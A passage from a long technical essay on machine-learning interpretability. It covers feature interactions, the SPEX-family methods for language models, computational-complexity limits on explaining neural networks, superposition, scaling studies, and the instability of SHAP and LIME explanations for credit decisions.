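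The limit also applies only to variables that people have to consider all at once. People get around it by grouping things, as when a baker treats "cream the butter, sugar and egg" as one step. The lender's rule has a three-way interaction, but "two out of three" is easy to understand. A rule that approves anyone who meets at least ten of nineteen conditions has 262,144 nonzero terms besides the constant, but it still fits into one sentence. So the number of terms is a poor measure of difficulty when the interactions follow a simple pattern, though nothing in training requires them to.

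### When variables go together

So far the variables have been independent, but real variables usually aren't. For example, people with higher incomes may also tend to have been in their jobs longer.

In the extreme case, everyone in a lender's records either has both a sufficient income and two years in the job or has neither. The formulas $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $x_1x_2$ then all give the same output for every past applicant. The first uses only income, the second uses only time in the job, the third averages the two, and the fourth contains an interaction. No one can tell from the records which formula is right, so training could produce any of them.

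Knowing the formula doesn't determine the explanation either. Suppose the formula is $x_1$, which records whether an applicant meets the income condition. Half of all applicants meet both the income and time-in-job conditions, the other half meet neither, and the lender refuses someone who meets neither. One way to compute Shapley values measures what each variable reveals about the output, by averaging over real applicants who share the known facts. Since a short time in the job then reveals a low income, each variable gets −1/4, although the formula doesn't use time in the job. Another way measures how the formula uses each variable, by combining the applicant's details with other people's, including combinations that never occur. Income then gets −1/2 and time in the job gets 0. If the second variable were ethnicity, only the first method would attribute part of the refusal to it.

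Correlation also makes it harder to separate single effects from interactions. *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) notes that the decomposition is generally not unique without further constraints. A common constraint requires each interaction to be uncorrelated with the smaller terms made from its own variables. Under mild assumptions, this makes the decomposition unique, but the result depends on the population. For example, if the two conditions are independent and equally likely to hold or fail, the pair term accounts for a third of the variance of $x_1x_2$. If they always coincide, a single effect reproduces the formula completely. In practice, the separation is also inexact because researchers have to estimate how the variables are distributed from limited data, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) points out.

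### Additive models with a few pairs

The million terms for 20 variables are only an upper limit. Many statisticians expect a few small interactions to describe most phenomena well, an idea known as "sparsity of effects". In 2013 Yin Lou, Rich Caruana and colleagues put this into practice by extending additive models with selected pairs, a step that *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) also describes. With $P$ as the set of chosen pairs, the model is

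$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{(i,j) \in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each pair of variables can be shown on a coloured grid, with one variable along each side and the colour showing the effect. A model with 20 variables and ten pairs can then be shown in 30 pictures, one for each variable and one for each pair.

Adding pairwise interactions to an additive model does not improve its fit to the lender's rule, because the rule's only interaction is among all three variables. The best-fitting additive model captures three quarters of the variance. It outputs −1/4, 1/4, 3/4 or 5/4 for an applicant who meets none, one, two or three conditions, so a cut-off at 1/2 gets all eight decisions right. The missing quarter of the variance may not matter if the lender only has to explain its decisions, but it might matter if the lender has to explain how far an applicant was from approval.

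### Searching for interactions in language models

With text, each word can be a variable, and a review of 1,000 words has more than $10^{301}$ possible terms. Nobody can test them all, so methods for language models rely on most of them being negligible. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for the few large terms. It hides many selections of words, runs the model on each version, and fits an expansion like the one with $z_1z_2z_3$ above, where each $z$ now records whether a word is hidden. It chooses the selections so that each measurement mixes many possible terms. It then works out which term dominates the mixture by using an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal.

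They tested the result on new versions of the text with random words hidden. The table gives $R^2$ for SPEX and for LIME, which uses single effects only. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the model's output that an explanation reproduces.

| Text | Average number of terms in SPEX | R² of SPEX | R² of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 370 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 114 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
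| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 82 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Question answering, 64–127 sentences | 73 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Question answering, 512–1,023 words | 36 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

A long review needs fewer terms than it has words, which supports the reply that models use few interactions. But the fit gets worse as reviews get longer, so some of the fall in the number of terms probably reflects effects that the search missed. The scores also describe how the model reacts to text with about half the words hidden, which is not how people normally use the model. The longest reviews each took about 43,000 runs of the model.

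SPEX can find interactions that single effects miss. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, an altered trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model answered incorrectly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the errors mainly to the two occurrences of "trolley", but *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing them with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference. SPEX found a four-way interaction between both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever". When the researchers replaced all four words with synonyms, the failure rate fell to nearly zero. This is a good check on the explanation because it tests whether the model behaves as predicted when the input changes.

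Later methods need fewer runs of the model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed in *ProxySPEX* that a large interaction usually comes with large effects for smaller groups of the same words. Boosted trees learn such patterns well, so ProxySPEX fits them to the language model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matches SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and about 200 terms are enough to keep the accuracy of the full set of trees. It does less well when the smaller effects are missing. Lender A's model is an extreme case, since it has a pair effect and no single effects.

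Interactions found in the trees describe the language model only as accurately as the trees imitate it. ProxySHAP, the method of Thies and colleagues, can correct for this by estimating the interactions in the trees' errors and adding them back. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets, and it works with more than 1,000 variables when the correction is left out. The correction gets noisier as the interactions involve more variables. By Thies and colleagues' rule of thumb, correcting three-way interactions among 1,000 words would take far more than a million runs.

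Other researchers have found the same sparsity without these search methods. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduced a language model's output on every version of a text made by hiding some of its words. That can still be a lot to read, because 3% of the possible interactions is about 31 for ten words but over 31,000 for twenty. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) found sparse interactions in a dozen language models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. It also gives conditions that mathematically imply sparsity, but one of them is that interactions among very many words are negligible, which is part of what a sceptic would doubt.

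Some explanatory tasks don't require measuring interactions. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for the attention heads (components that move information between words) that a model relies on for arithmetic. A search that measured only the effects of individual heads did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500, although the original ProxySPEX experiments used 5,000. Finding which parts matter is easier than finding how they work together, but someone who wants to know what to change will often need to know how they work together.

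Even a correct list of interactions takes work to read. Kang and colleagues say that reading interactions by hand is slow, and Butler and colleagues acknowledge that they are harder to follow than single effects. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", a reader can easily see why "never" and "fails" belong together. When SPEX was applied to a small Llama model's answer to the trolley problem, it found an interaction between "trolley" and the word "A" at the start of the text, whose meaning is less obvious.

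## Does a model become harder to explain as it grows?

SPEX explained film reviews less accurately as they got longer. A longer review gives a language model more inputs but no more parameters, so a model can become harder to explain without getting bigger in the usual sense. "Size" can mean the number of inputs, the number of parameters, the depth (how many layers a calculation passes through) or how much the inputs interact. These can grow separately, as in the following models.

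| Model | Inputs | Parameters | Hidden layers | Interactions in the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1,000,000 | 1,000,001 | 0 | None |
| 500 boosted trees, five questions deep | 10 | 31,500 | Not layered | Up to five variables at once |
| Two-neuron network | 2 | 8 | 1 | All of the variance |

The boosted trees' parameters are 15,500 thresholds and 16,000 output values. The two-neuron network computes lender A's rule from the previous section, which gives 1 to applicants with either a credit card or a car loan but not both:

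$$\max(0,\; x_1+x_2) - 2\max(0,\; x_1+x_2-1)$$

Each variable in the linear model has the same effect in every case, even though the model is enormous. In the network, which has only eight parameters, the effect of the card depends on the loan.

### The same questions for three kinds of model

Complexity theory measures difficulty more exactly, by how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) applies this measure to questions that a refused applicant might ask. It compares decision diagrams (decision trees whose branches may merge), linear classifiers (weighted sums with a cut-off) and multilayer neural networks, all with yes-or-no inputs.

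| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of facts that would have to change? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts fix the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of facts that fixes the decision? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
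| How many possible applicants with these facts would the lender approve? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which usually makes the problem manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer, but no known method always finds one quickly. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a counterexample, but there is no known quick way to rule out all counterexamples. For a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, even checking a proposed answer can be as hard as a coNP-complete problem. A #P-complete problem asks for the number of solutions, and theorists believe these problems are harder still. All these results assume, as most computer scientists do, that no quick method exists for the hard classes.

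Large linear classifiers can be explained quickly because a computer can rank their variables. It works out how far each change would push the score towards the cut-off, then makes the largest changes first until the decision flips. This takes less than a second for a million weights. The explanation may still be too long to read. Suppose a rule approves anyone who meets at least 500,000 of a million conditions, and an applicant meets 600,000. Every sufficient reason for the approval lists at least 500,000 conditions.

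Questions about explaining neural networks are hard to answer because a network can represent any logical formula. If inputs are 0 or 1, a neuron that computes $\max(0, 1-x)$ outputs "not $x$", and one that computes $\max(0, x_1+\dots+x_n-(n-1))$ outputs 1 only if all its inputs are 1. A quick method for answering these questions for every network would therefore also solve hard problems in logic.

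The table supports the common view that networks are harder to explain than linear models or trees. It doesn't rank linear models against trees, because finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder for a tree, while counting approvals is harder for a linear model. Counting becomes manageable for a linear model if its weights are small whole numbers, like the points on a scorecard. For other weights, a computer can approximate the count as closely as anyone likes. Barceló and colleagues show that neither restricting the weights nor approximating the count works for networks in general.

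### Depth, width and the number of parts

The hardness results for networks hold even for a small, fixed number of layers, so the classes in the table can't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues therefore used a finer scale, called parameterised complexity, which measures how the computation required depends on one chosen quantity, separately from the overall size of the problem. On this scale, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with six. This is some evidence that depth matters, but the proof covers only one of the questions, limits the precision of the weights, and assumes that a certain series of complexity classes keeps getting harder.

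A shallow network can still be hard to explain. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, prove that finding a small sufficient reason is hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

For Shapley values, width matters more than depth, at least in one simple kind of network. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, studied binarized networks, in which every weight and every signal between neurons is +1 or −1. Computing exact Shapley values is hard with a single hidden layer, but it takes polynomial time if the width is fixed, however many layers there are. The cost of turning the network into a form that allows this grows as

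$$R^W \cdot \text{poly}(D, n)$$

where $W$ is the number of neurons in a layer, $D$ is the number of layers, $n$ is the number of inputs, and $R$ is a limit on how many active inputs a neuron needs before it switches on. With $R = 10$, widening the layers from five neurons to ten multiplies the first factor by 100,000. Doubling the number of layers affects only the polynomial. Large language models have layers thousands of neurons wide, so the method is no direct help with them.

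A model built from small parts can also be hard to explain. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies ensembles, which combine the votes of several models. A computer can quickly check a sufficient reason for one decision tree, but not for a vote among many trees, even if no tree exceeds a small fixed size. Several kinds of explanation become tractable again when the ensemble has only a few trees, but the problem is intractable with as few as two linear models.

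As with additive models, exact Shapley values are easier to compute for a tree ensemble's score than for its decision. Marzouk and colleagues give a fast method for the score, whereas Bassan and colleagues prove that the computation is hard when the trees decide by majority vote. The score is a sum of the trees' outputs, so its Shapley values can be found by adding up those of the individual trees. This does not work for a majority vote because it is not a sum.

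Additive models show most clearly that structure can matter more than size. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason takes polynomial time when each variable has a few fixed values, even if every component is a neural network. This works because a computer can run each component on all its possible values and then rank the variables as in a linear model. For an ordinary neural network with the same inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Continuous inputs can remove the additive model's advantage, so sorting a variable such as income into bands can make a model easier to explain without removing any variables.

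Some questions are hard to answer even about these models. Proving that a variable never changes any decision is coNP-complete for an additive classifier with a few fixed values per variable. A variable can visibly affect the score but never by enough to change a decision, and proving this may require searching a huge number of combinations of values. Someone who wants proof that an applicant's postcode never changes the decision of a lender's model would face this problem.

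### Explaining realistic cases

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of the other facts, even an impossible one such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. A lender might reasonably want to ignore such applicants, but recognising them often requires a second model. *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) proves that, under mild conditions, the explanation then becomes at least as hard to compute as it would be for the second model alone. For example, finding the smallest change that flips a decision tree's output normally takes polynomial time, but it becomes NP-complete when a neural network is used to identify realistic applicants, even though the tree is no larger.

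The problem is NP-complete even if both models are linear. One model can require a sum to be at most some target, and the other can require it to be at least that target. The computer must then select numbers that add up to exactly the target, which is a classic hard problem called subset sum.

Explaining a model's behaviour on average can be easier than explaining one decision. Under the two-of-three rule, the chance that the lender treats two random applicants alike is 1/2 if they need not share any facts, 5/8 if they share the same answer on income, 3/4 if they also share the same answer on payments, and 1 if they share all three. Requiring another shared fact never lowers this average. For a single applicant, though, adding a fact can lower an anchor's precision, as when adding the clean record to "low income" lowered it from 3/4 to 1/2.

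In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues use this difference. A computer can start with all the variables and remove them one at a time, keeping the average above a chosen level, until no more can be removed. This takes polynomial time even for a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed dataset. The corresponding task for a single decision is NP-hard. An auditor with a file of past applications may therefore be able to get a guaranteed answer about which variables matter overall, even when an applicant cannot get one about their own refusal. The guarantee covers only the applications in the file.

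### Searching for circuits

A circuit is the group of neurons behind some behaviour, and its size depends on the cases it has to cover. In network B, which checks pairs of conditions, one neuron alone gives the right output for an applicant who meets only the income and payment conditions. A circuit that matches the network on all eight kinds of applicant needs all four neurons.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a small circuit that works for one input is NP-complete, and that requiring it to work for every input makes the problem Σ₂ᵖ-complete. These problems are no easier for shallow networks. Accepting a circuit somewhat larger than the smallest one doesn't help in general, because finding a good approximation is also intractable. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that the gap between working for one input and working for all inputs partly explains why a circuit can look faithful on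 test cases and then fail on others.

Finding a circuit that works for one input, together with one neuron whose removal breaks it, is a more modest task that takes polynomial time. Many of the circuit's other neurons may be superfluous. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published an automated method that removes one component at a time and leaves it out if the behaviour barely changes. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such a method is well suited to the modest task, which would explain why it often finds a useful circuit but not the smallest one. The circuits researchers find can also depend heavily on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes an experiment in which paraphrasing the prompts for the same behaviour markedly changed the circuit one search method found.

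### What hardness implies for a particular model

A complexity class describes how hard a problem can get across all models of some kind, not how hard it is for any single model. Neural networks can be very hard to explain in the worst case, but anyone can completely explain one that has learned the two-of-three rule after running it on eight inputs.

The same brute-force approach works for any model with few inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs allow 1,024 cases, so a computer could answer every question in the first complexity table exactly, even for a model with a trillion parameters. More parameters make each run slower, but each additional input doubles the number of runs. At a million runs per second, 20 inputs would take about a second and 60 about 36,500 years.

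Models with many inputs may also be easier to explain than the worst case suggests. Adolfi and colleagues accept that training might produce networks with a convenient structure, though they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because different search methods often disagree. They also note that a computer can translate the NP-complete circuit problems into logical satisfiability problems, which practical solvers often handle well despite poor worst-case performance. This approach isn't available when a circuit has to work on every input.

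If the usual assumptions hold, the results rule out a tool that quickly finds the smallest sufficient reason for any decision by any neural network. A vendor that promises one must be restricting the networks it covers or using an approximation that sometimes fails. The results concern the work a computer has to do, and Barceló and colleagues don't claim that this is the right definition of interpretability for people. The 500,000-condition reason shows how far ease of computation can differ from ease of human understanding.

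### Superposition and composition

Complexity theory covers any network that someone could construct. Researchers have proposed more specific reasons why trained networks are hard to interpret.

In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several concepts. Nelson Elhage and colleagues described it in 2022. Singh's *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) includes it among the interpretability findings on transformers, the design behind most large language models.

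Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose they have to represent three concepts, and each concept sets the neurons to a different pair of values:

$$c_1 = (1,\, 0), \quad c_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad c_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To test for a concept, the next layer multiplies the two neurons' values by the concept's own pair of numbers and adds the results. If only the first concept is present, the three tests give 1, −1/2 and −1/2. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the first concept. But the first neuron is active for all three concepts, so someone who studied only that neuron would find no single meaning for it.

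The arrangement works less well when concepts occur together. If the first two are both present, their tests each give 1/2 instead of 1. If all three are present, their values cancel out and both neurons are at zero, as if no concept were present. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, such as chess and photosynthesis, and text contains many of these.

It isn't obvious whether growth makes superposition better or worse. A wider network has room to give more concepts their own neurons, but it may also learn more concepts. Researchers have tools, such as sparse autoencoders, for separating overlapping concepts, so a neuron with several meanings may still be explainable.

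Adding layers also makes a model harder to explain. Each layer works on the results of the one before, so the meaning of a neuron deep in the network depends on everything that feeds into it. In a network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons each, a million paths lead from any one input to the output. A fourth such layer adds about 10,000 weights but multiplies the number of paths by 100. Singh notes that a transformer with 70 billion parameters has thousands of attention heads across dozens of layers.

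More paths do not always mean a longer explanation. Lender A's two-neuron calculation shows whether one of two numbers is 1 and the other 0. A deep network could use this calculation 19 times in a row to find out whether an applicant has an odd number of 20 possible credit products. Any sufficient reason for the output would have to list whether the applicant has each of the 20 products, because changing any one of these facts reverses the result. But a mechanistic explanation could be very short, because the network just goes through the products one by one and keeps track of whether the count is odd or even. In this case depth makes the mechanism easier to describe because every step is the same, but ordinary training does not reward a network for repeating the same step.

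### Larger vision models

Theory does not settle whether the models people actually train become harder to explain as they grow. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 image classifiers with between 6.9 million and 302.8 million parameters. They trained seven from scratch and started the other four from weights pretrained on large image collections. They ran each experiment with three random seeds.

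The models classified chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19, chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, and photographs of pets. Each dataset came with masks that marked the relevant part of the image, such as the infected area or the animal. Cedro and Chlebus used five post-hoc methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, to show which parts of an image had influenced the model. They then measured in two ways how well the highlighted areas matched the masks. They compared the highest-ranked pixels with the mask, and they checked whether evidence for the answer lay inside the mask and evidence against it outside.

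In most of the statistical comparisons, models with more layers and parameters did not have better explanations, and smaller models often matched or beat them. Starting from trained weights usually improved the predictions but did not consistently improve how well the highlighted areas matched the masks. Some models predicted well even though their highlighted areas barely overlapped with the masks.

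It's hard to tell whether a poor match is due to the explanation or the model. If a classifier recognises a collapsed lung by a tube that doctors have already inserted, a faithful explanation will highlight the tube and get a low score. Scores also depend on the size of the masks, which cover about 30% of a pet photograph on average but only 1.4% of a collapsed-lung X-ray. Pixels chosen at random would therefore score very differently on the two.

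The range of sizes is also less informative than it looks, because the two largest models are vision transformers, which differ from the others in design and in their earlier training. Within a single design trained from scratch, the largest model has less than four times as many parameters as the smallest. The study is good evidence against assuming that a bigger image model will come with better explanations, but it can't show what would happen over a thousandfold increase in parameters.

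### Language models built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) at the company Guide Labs covered a much wider range in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They trained language models across a roughly thousandfold range of compute. Some predicted the next token, and others were diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. The team trained both kinds with and without a part designed to make them interpretable.

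This part, the concept module, sits between the main network and the final layer that scores possible tokens. Its training needed text labelled with concepts, so the team built a system that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text. The module splits the network's internal state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder. In outline, the score of a token $y$ is

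$$\ell_y = (h_{\text{known}} + h_{\text{unknown}} + h_{\text{rest}})^\top W_y$$

where $W_y$ contains the final layer's weights for that token. Because the score is a sum, a reader can see exactly how much each part contributed. Developers can also strengthen or weaken a known concept and see how the output changes.

The module made the models slightly worse for a given amount of compute, but the gap did not grow with scale. All the interpretability measures improved with scale. Larger models predicted the concepts in a text more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts more cleanly, and relied less on the remainder. Their internal representations of concepts also matched the human labels more closely.

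The team then trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, 4% of them in the concept module. Trends from the smaller models closely predicted three of its four interpretability measures. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that had used two to 16 times as much compute. So the interpretable design did not greatly reduce performance at this size.

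These results contradict the idea that a language model must become more opaque as it grows. But the sum explains only the last step. If Steerling-8B gives a high score to "refuse" because the concept "credit risk" is active, the module shows exactly how much that concept contributed, but not how the main network, with its billions of parameters, detected "credit risk" in the first place. In Lipton's terms, the final calculation is decomposable, but the model as a whole is still not simulatable.

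Some of the improvement may also come from greater general ability, since recognising the concepts in a text is a prediction task and larger models tend to be better at those. The measures also require a concept module, so they can't show whether ordinary language models, which lack one, become easier to interpret as they grow. Madsen and colleagues present no evidence for models the size of Kimi K3, which has 350 times as many parameters as Steerling-8B.

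Training may matter more than size, which would explain why the vision and language results differ. Cedro and Chlebus explained models not trained to be explainable, and additional parameters did not reliably help. Guide Labs rewarded its models for using labelled concepts, and the larger ones learned to do this better. Since the two teams also used different kinds of model and measured different things, this explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it.

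### What size alone predicts

Doubling the number of active parameters doubles the work of tracing an output by hand. The parameter count also limits how long a complete description of the model needs to be. For example, eleven numbers are enough to describe a scorecard with ten weights and a constant. The number of possible inputs sets another limit, because a table listing the output for every possible input also describes the model completely.

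For Kimi K3, both limits are far too high to be useful. A good explanation of one of its outputs would have to rely on a simpler pattern in what it computes, and its parameter count doesn't show whether such a pattern exists.

A lender that wants to be able to explain its decisions can limit the number of variables and the interactions among them before training. If its boosted trees are only two questions deep, the score is a sum of effects that each involve one or two variables. Increasing the number of trees from 500 to 50,000 would give the model 100 times as many parameters without adding interactions among three or more variables.

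## How reliable are approximate explanations?

A lender that keeps a complex model will usually explain its refusals with a post-hoc method such as SHAP, LIME or a search for counterfactuals. The explanation can be inaccurate because the method estimates its numbers from a sample, or because it relies on a simpler model that fits the original badly. It can also depend on a baseline or setting that the lender chose. Even if the calculation is exact, the explanation may leave out what the applicant wants to know. More computing time reduces the sampling error but does little to fix the other problems.

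### Running SHAP twice

SHAP uses the model's average output for each set of known facts. With many variables, computing all these averages exactly usually takes too long, so the general-purpose versions use only some of the sets. They also fill in the unknown facts from a small sample of other people, called the "background". A second run may draw a different sample and give different numbers.

This matters most when two variables have similar shares. Under the two-of-three rule, the refused applicant's income and time in the job both have a Shapley value of −1/3. If the lender estimates these values from 100 random applicants, one of the two will appear more important by chance in about 96% of runs, although the gap will average only about 0.045. Two independent runs will give different main reasons nearly half the time.

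In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured the problem using five kinds of model trained on four real datasets, two of them about credit. They kept each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times with a background of 100 people, a size that SHAP's tutorials often use. On Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, a neural network's top-ranked variable differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. A sampling method designed to better represent the data reduced this to 32.0%.

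The top variable was much more stable on the two smallest datasets, where it stayed first in 96% to 97% of runs. But one applicant in the small German Credit dataset still got two lists of three main reasons with nothing in common. One list contained the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, and the other contained savings, the checking account and credit history. The attributions usually changed little between runs, but when several variables have nearly equal shares, a small change can reorder them. This happened even for some very confident predictions.

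Explanations can also agree between runs and still be inaccurate. Hwang and colleagues also tried replacing the random background with a few representative points, which made repeated runs much more alike. But on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three variables then differed from the full-data result by more than a benchmark for random reshuffling in 78% to 90% of comparisons. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP's rankings the most stable of the methods it tested, but that result is only relative.

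Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how the results vary. One run over 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per borrower. At that speed, a lender could explain one refusal 100 times in about 16 minutes, so computing time is a weak reason for reporting only one run.

### Surrogates that fit badly

LIME's simple formula may also not match the model. Fidelity, or how closely the two match, is usually measured by $R^2$, which *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) computes on altered copies of the case. A negative $R^2$ means that the formula predicts the model's outputs less accurately than a constant would.

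A surrogate can match the model well on average but poorly at the case being explained. In the experiments of *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026), most of the altered copies were relatively far from the case, and the surrogate matched the model more closely there than near the case. The paper recommends also checking the fit at the case, whether the altered copies are possible, and how much the explanation changes when someone refits the surrogate.

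Another way to test an explanation is to treat it as a rule and apply it to other people. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) did this for positive decisions on three lending datasets. LIME's explanations had false positive rates of 19.78%, 15.71% and 3.33%, so they sometimes predicted a positive outcome for people the model rejected. Explanations built to agree with the model's own rules had a false positive rate of zero.

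High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will predict well who repays loans. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found surrogates that closely matched a neural network but lost its predictive advantage over simpler models. Some predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Such surrogates can still be used to explain the network's decisions, but what they miss may be the reason the lender chose a network.

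### Choosing a comparison

Some explanations have no sampling error and use no surrogate model. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) puts a credit model's variables into six groups and compares a refused applicant with applicants who passed. Each comparison takes only 64 runs of the model, one for every combination of groups, so the Shapley values are exact and add up to the difference in score. As the paper points out, exact values do not show that the lender compared the applicant with the right people. A group can also be too broad to act on. If "revolving credit" counts against someone, the problem could be high use of their credit limit, a high balance or a low limit.

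Even for a scorecard that anyone can read, two correct calculations can give different main reasons for the same refusal, depending on which average the applicant is compared with. Official commentary on the US rules for refusal letters gives two example methods, according to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026). One compares the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, and the other with the average for those at or just above the pass mark. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 30 for their payment record. If the averages for all applicants are 35 and 40, income has the larger shortfall and is the main reason for the refusal. If the averages for those who barely passed are 30 and 45, the main reason is the payment record.

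### When methods disagree

Different methods can also give different answers even when each is applied correctly. For example, a score might be $3a + b$, and an applicant might have $a = 1$ and $b = 5$, where the average $a$ is 1 and the average $b$ is 2. The gradient is 3 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ looks more important. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives 3 for $a$ and 5 for $b$, so $b$ looks more important. The Shapley values are 0 for $a$ and 3 for $b$, because the applicant's $a$ is average and their $b$ is 3 above average.

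The best-known measurements of disagreement between explanation methods come from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients. Its tabular data described 4,937 criminal defendants with seven variables each and 1,000 German loan applicants with 20. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations in multiple cases, meaning that they tended to rank the variables in opposite orders. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, and at least as much about neural networks as about logistic regression. Sampling error can't explain much of this, because the researchers computed the Shapley values for the defendant data exactly and ran the other sampling methods until their results settled.

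Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often run into such disagreements. The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and companies and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed and one came from SHAP, participants chose SHAP 66.7% of the time. Many chose a method because of its theory or because it was newer, and others chose the explanation that better fitted their intuition. Intuition is a poor test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model would have shown that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, which would have looked wrong to a doctor.

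*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) considers cases in which the two sides have opposed interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer suspects discrimination. The side providing the explanation can often choose from many, including one that makes the decision look harmless, and an outsider has no uniquely correct explanation to compare it with. Using a common type of complex model on the German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 counterfactuals for each applicant. They conclude that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision. This is slightly overstated, because a precise question about a model can have an exact answer, but someone still has to choose the question.

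Researchers have since tried to reduce the disagreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training. Users then don't have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be misleading. SHAP and LIME still disagreed about a credit model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026). They shared eight of their ten most important variables, but LIME's top variable, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

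### Equally accurate models

An explanation can also change when the lender retrains its model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear model and a random forest (a set of decision trees whose predictions are combined) on the same diabetes data. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even in those cases. On the loan data, the researchers found that fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated for a typical applicant under a boosted-tree model also worked under logistic regression. These explanations may all be faithful, since the models are different. But if an equally accurate model would have led to different reasons, the stated reasons partly reflect the lender's choice of model.

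*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated variables can be faithful, stable and complete at once. When income and time in the job are correlated, one model may rely more on income and an equally good one more on time in the job. A faithful ranking puts income first for one model and second for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking has to put one variable ahead of the other, so no ranking can meet all three requirements.

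Completeness is probably the easiest to give up. The lender can report that income and time in the job counted together, without ranking them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that attributions to single variables can fail even for very simple functions when the variables are correlated, and it similarly proposes attributions for groups of variables. Another option is to average explanations over several trained models. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) does this for boosted trees, but the result describes the group of models instead of the one that made the decision.

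The top reason may be less affected than the others. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) found that, in Taiwanese credit card data, the strongest and weakest variables had similar ranks across models, while those in the middle often changed rank. A letter that lists several reasons may have to include some of these middle-ranked variables.

### What an exact explanation can rule out

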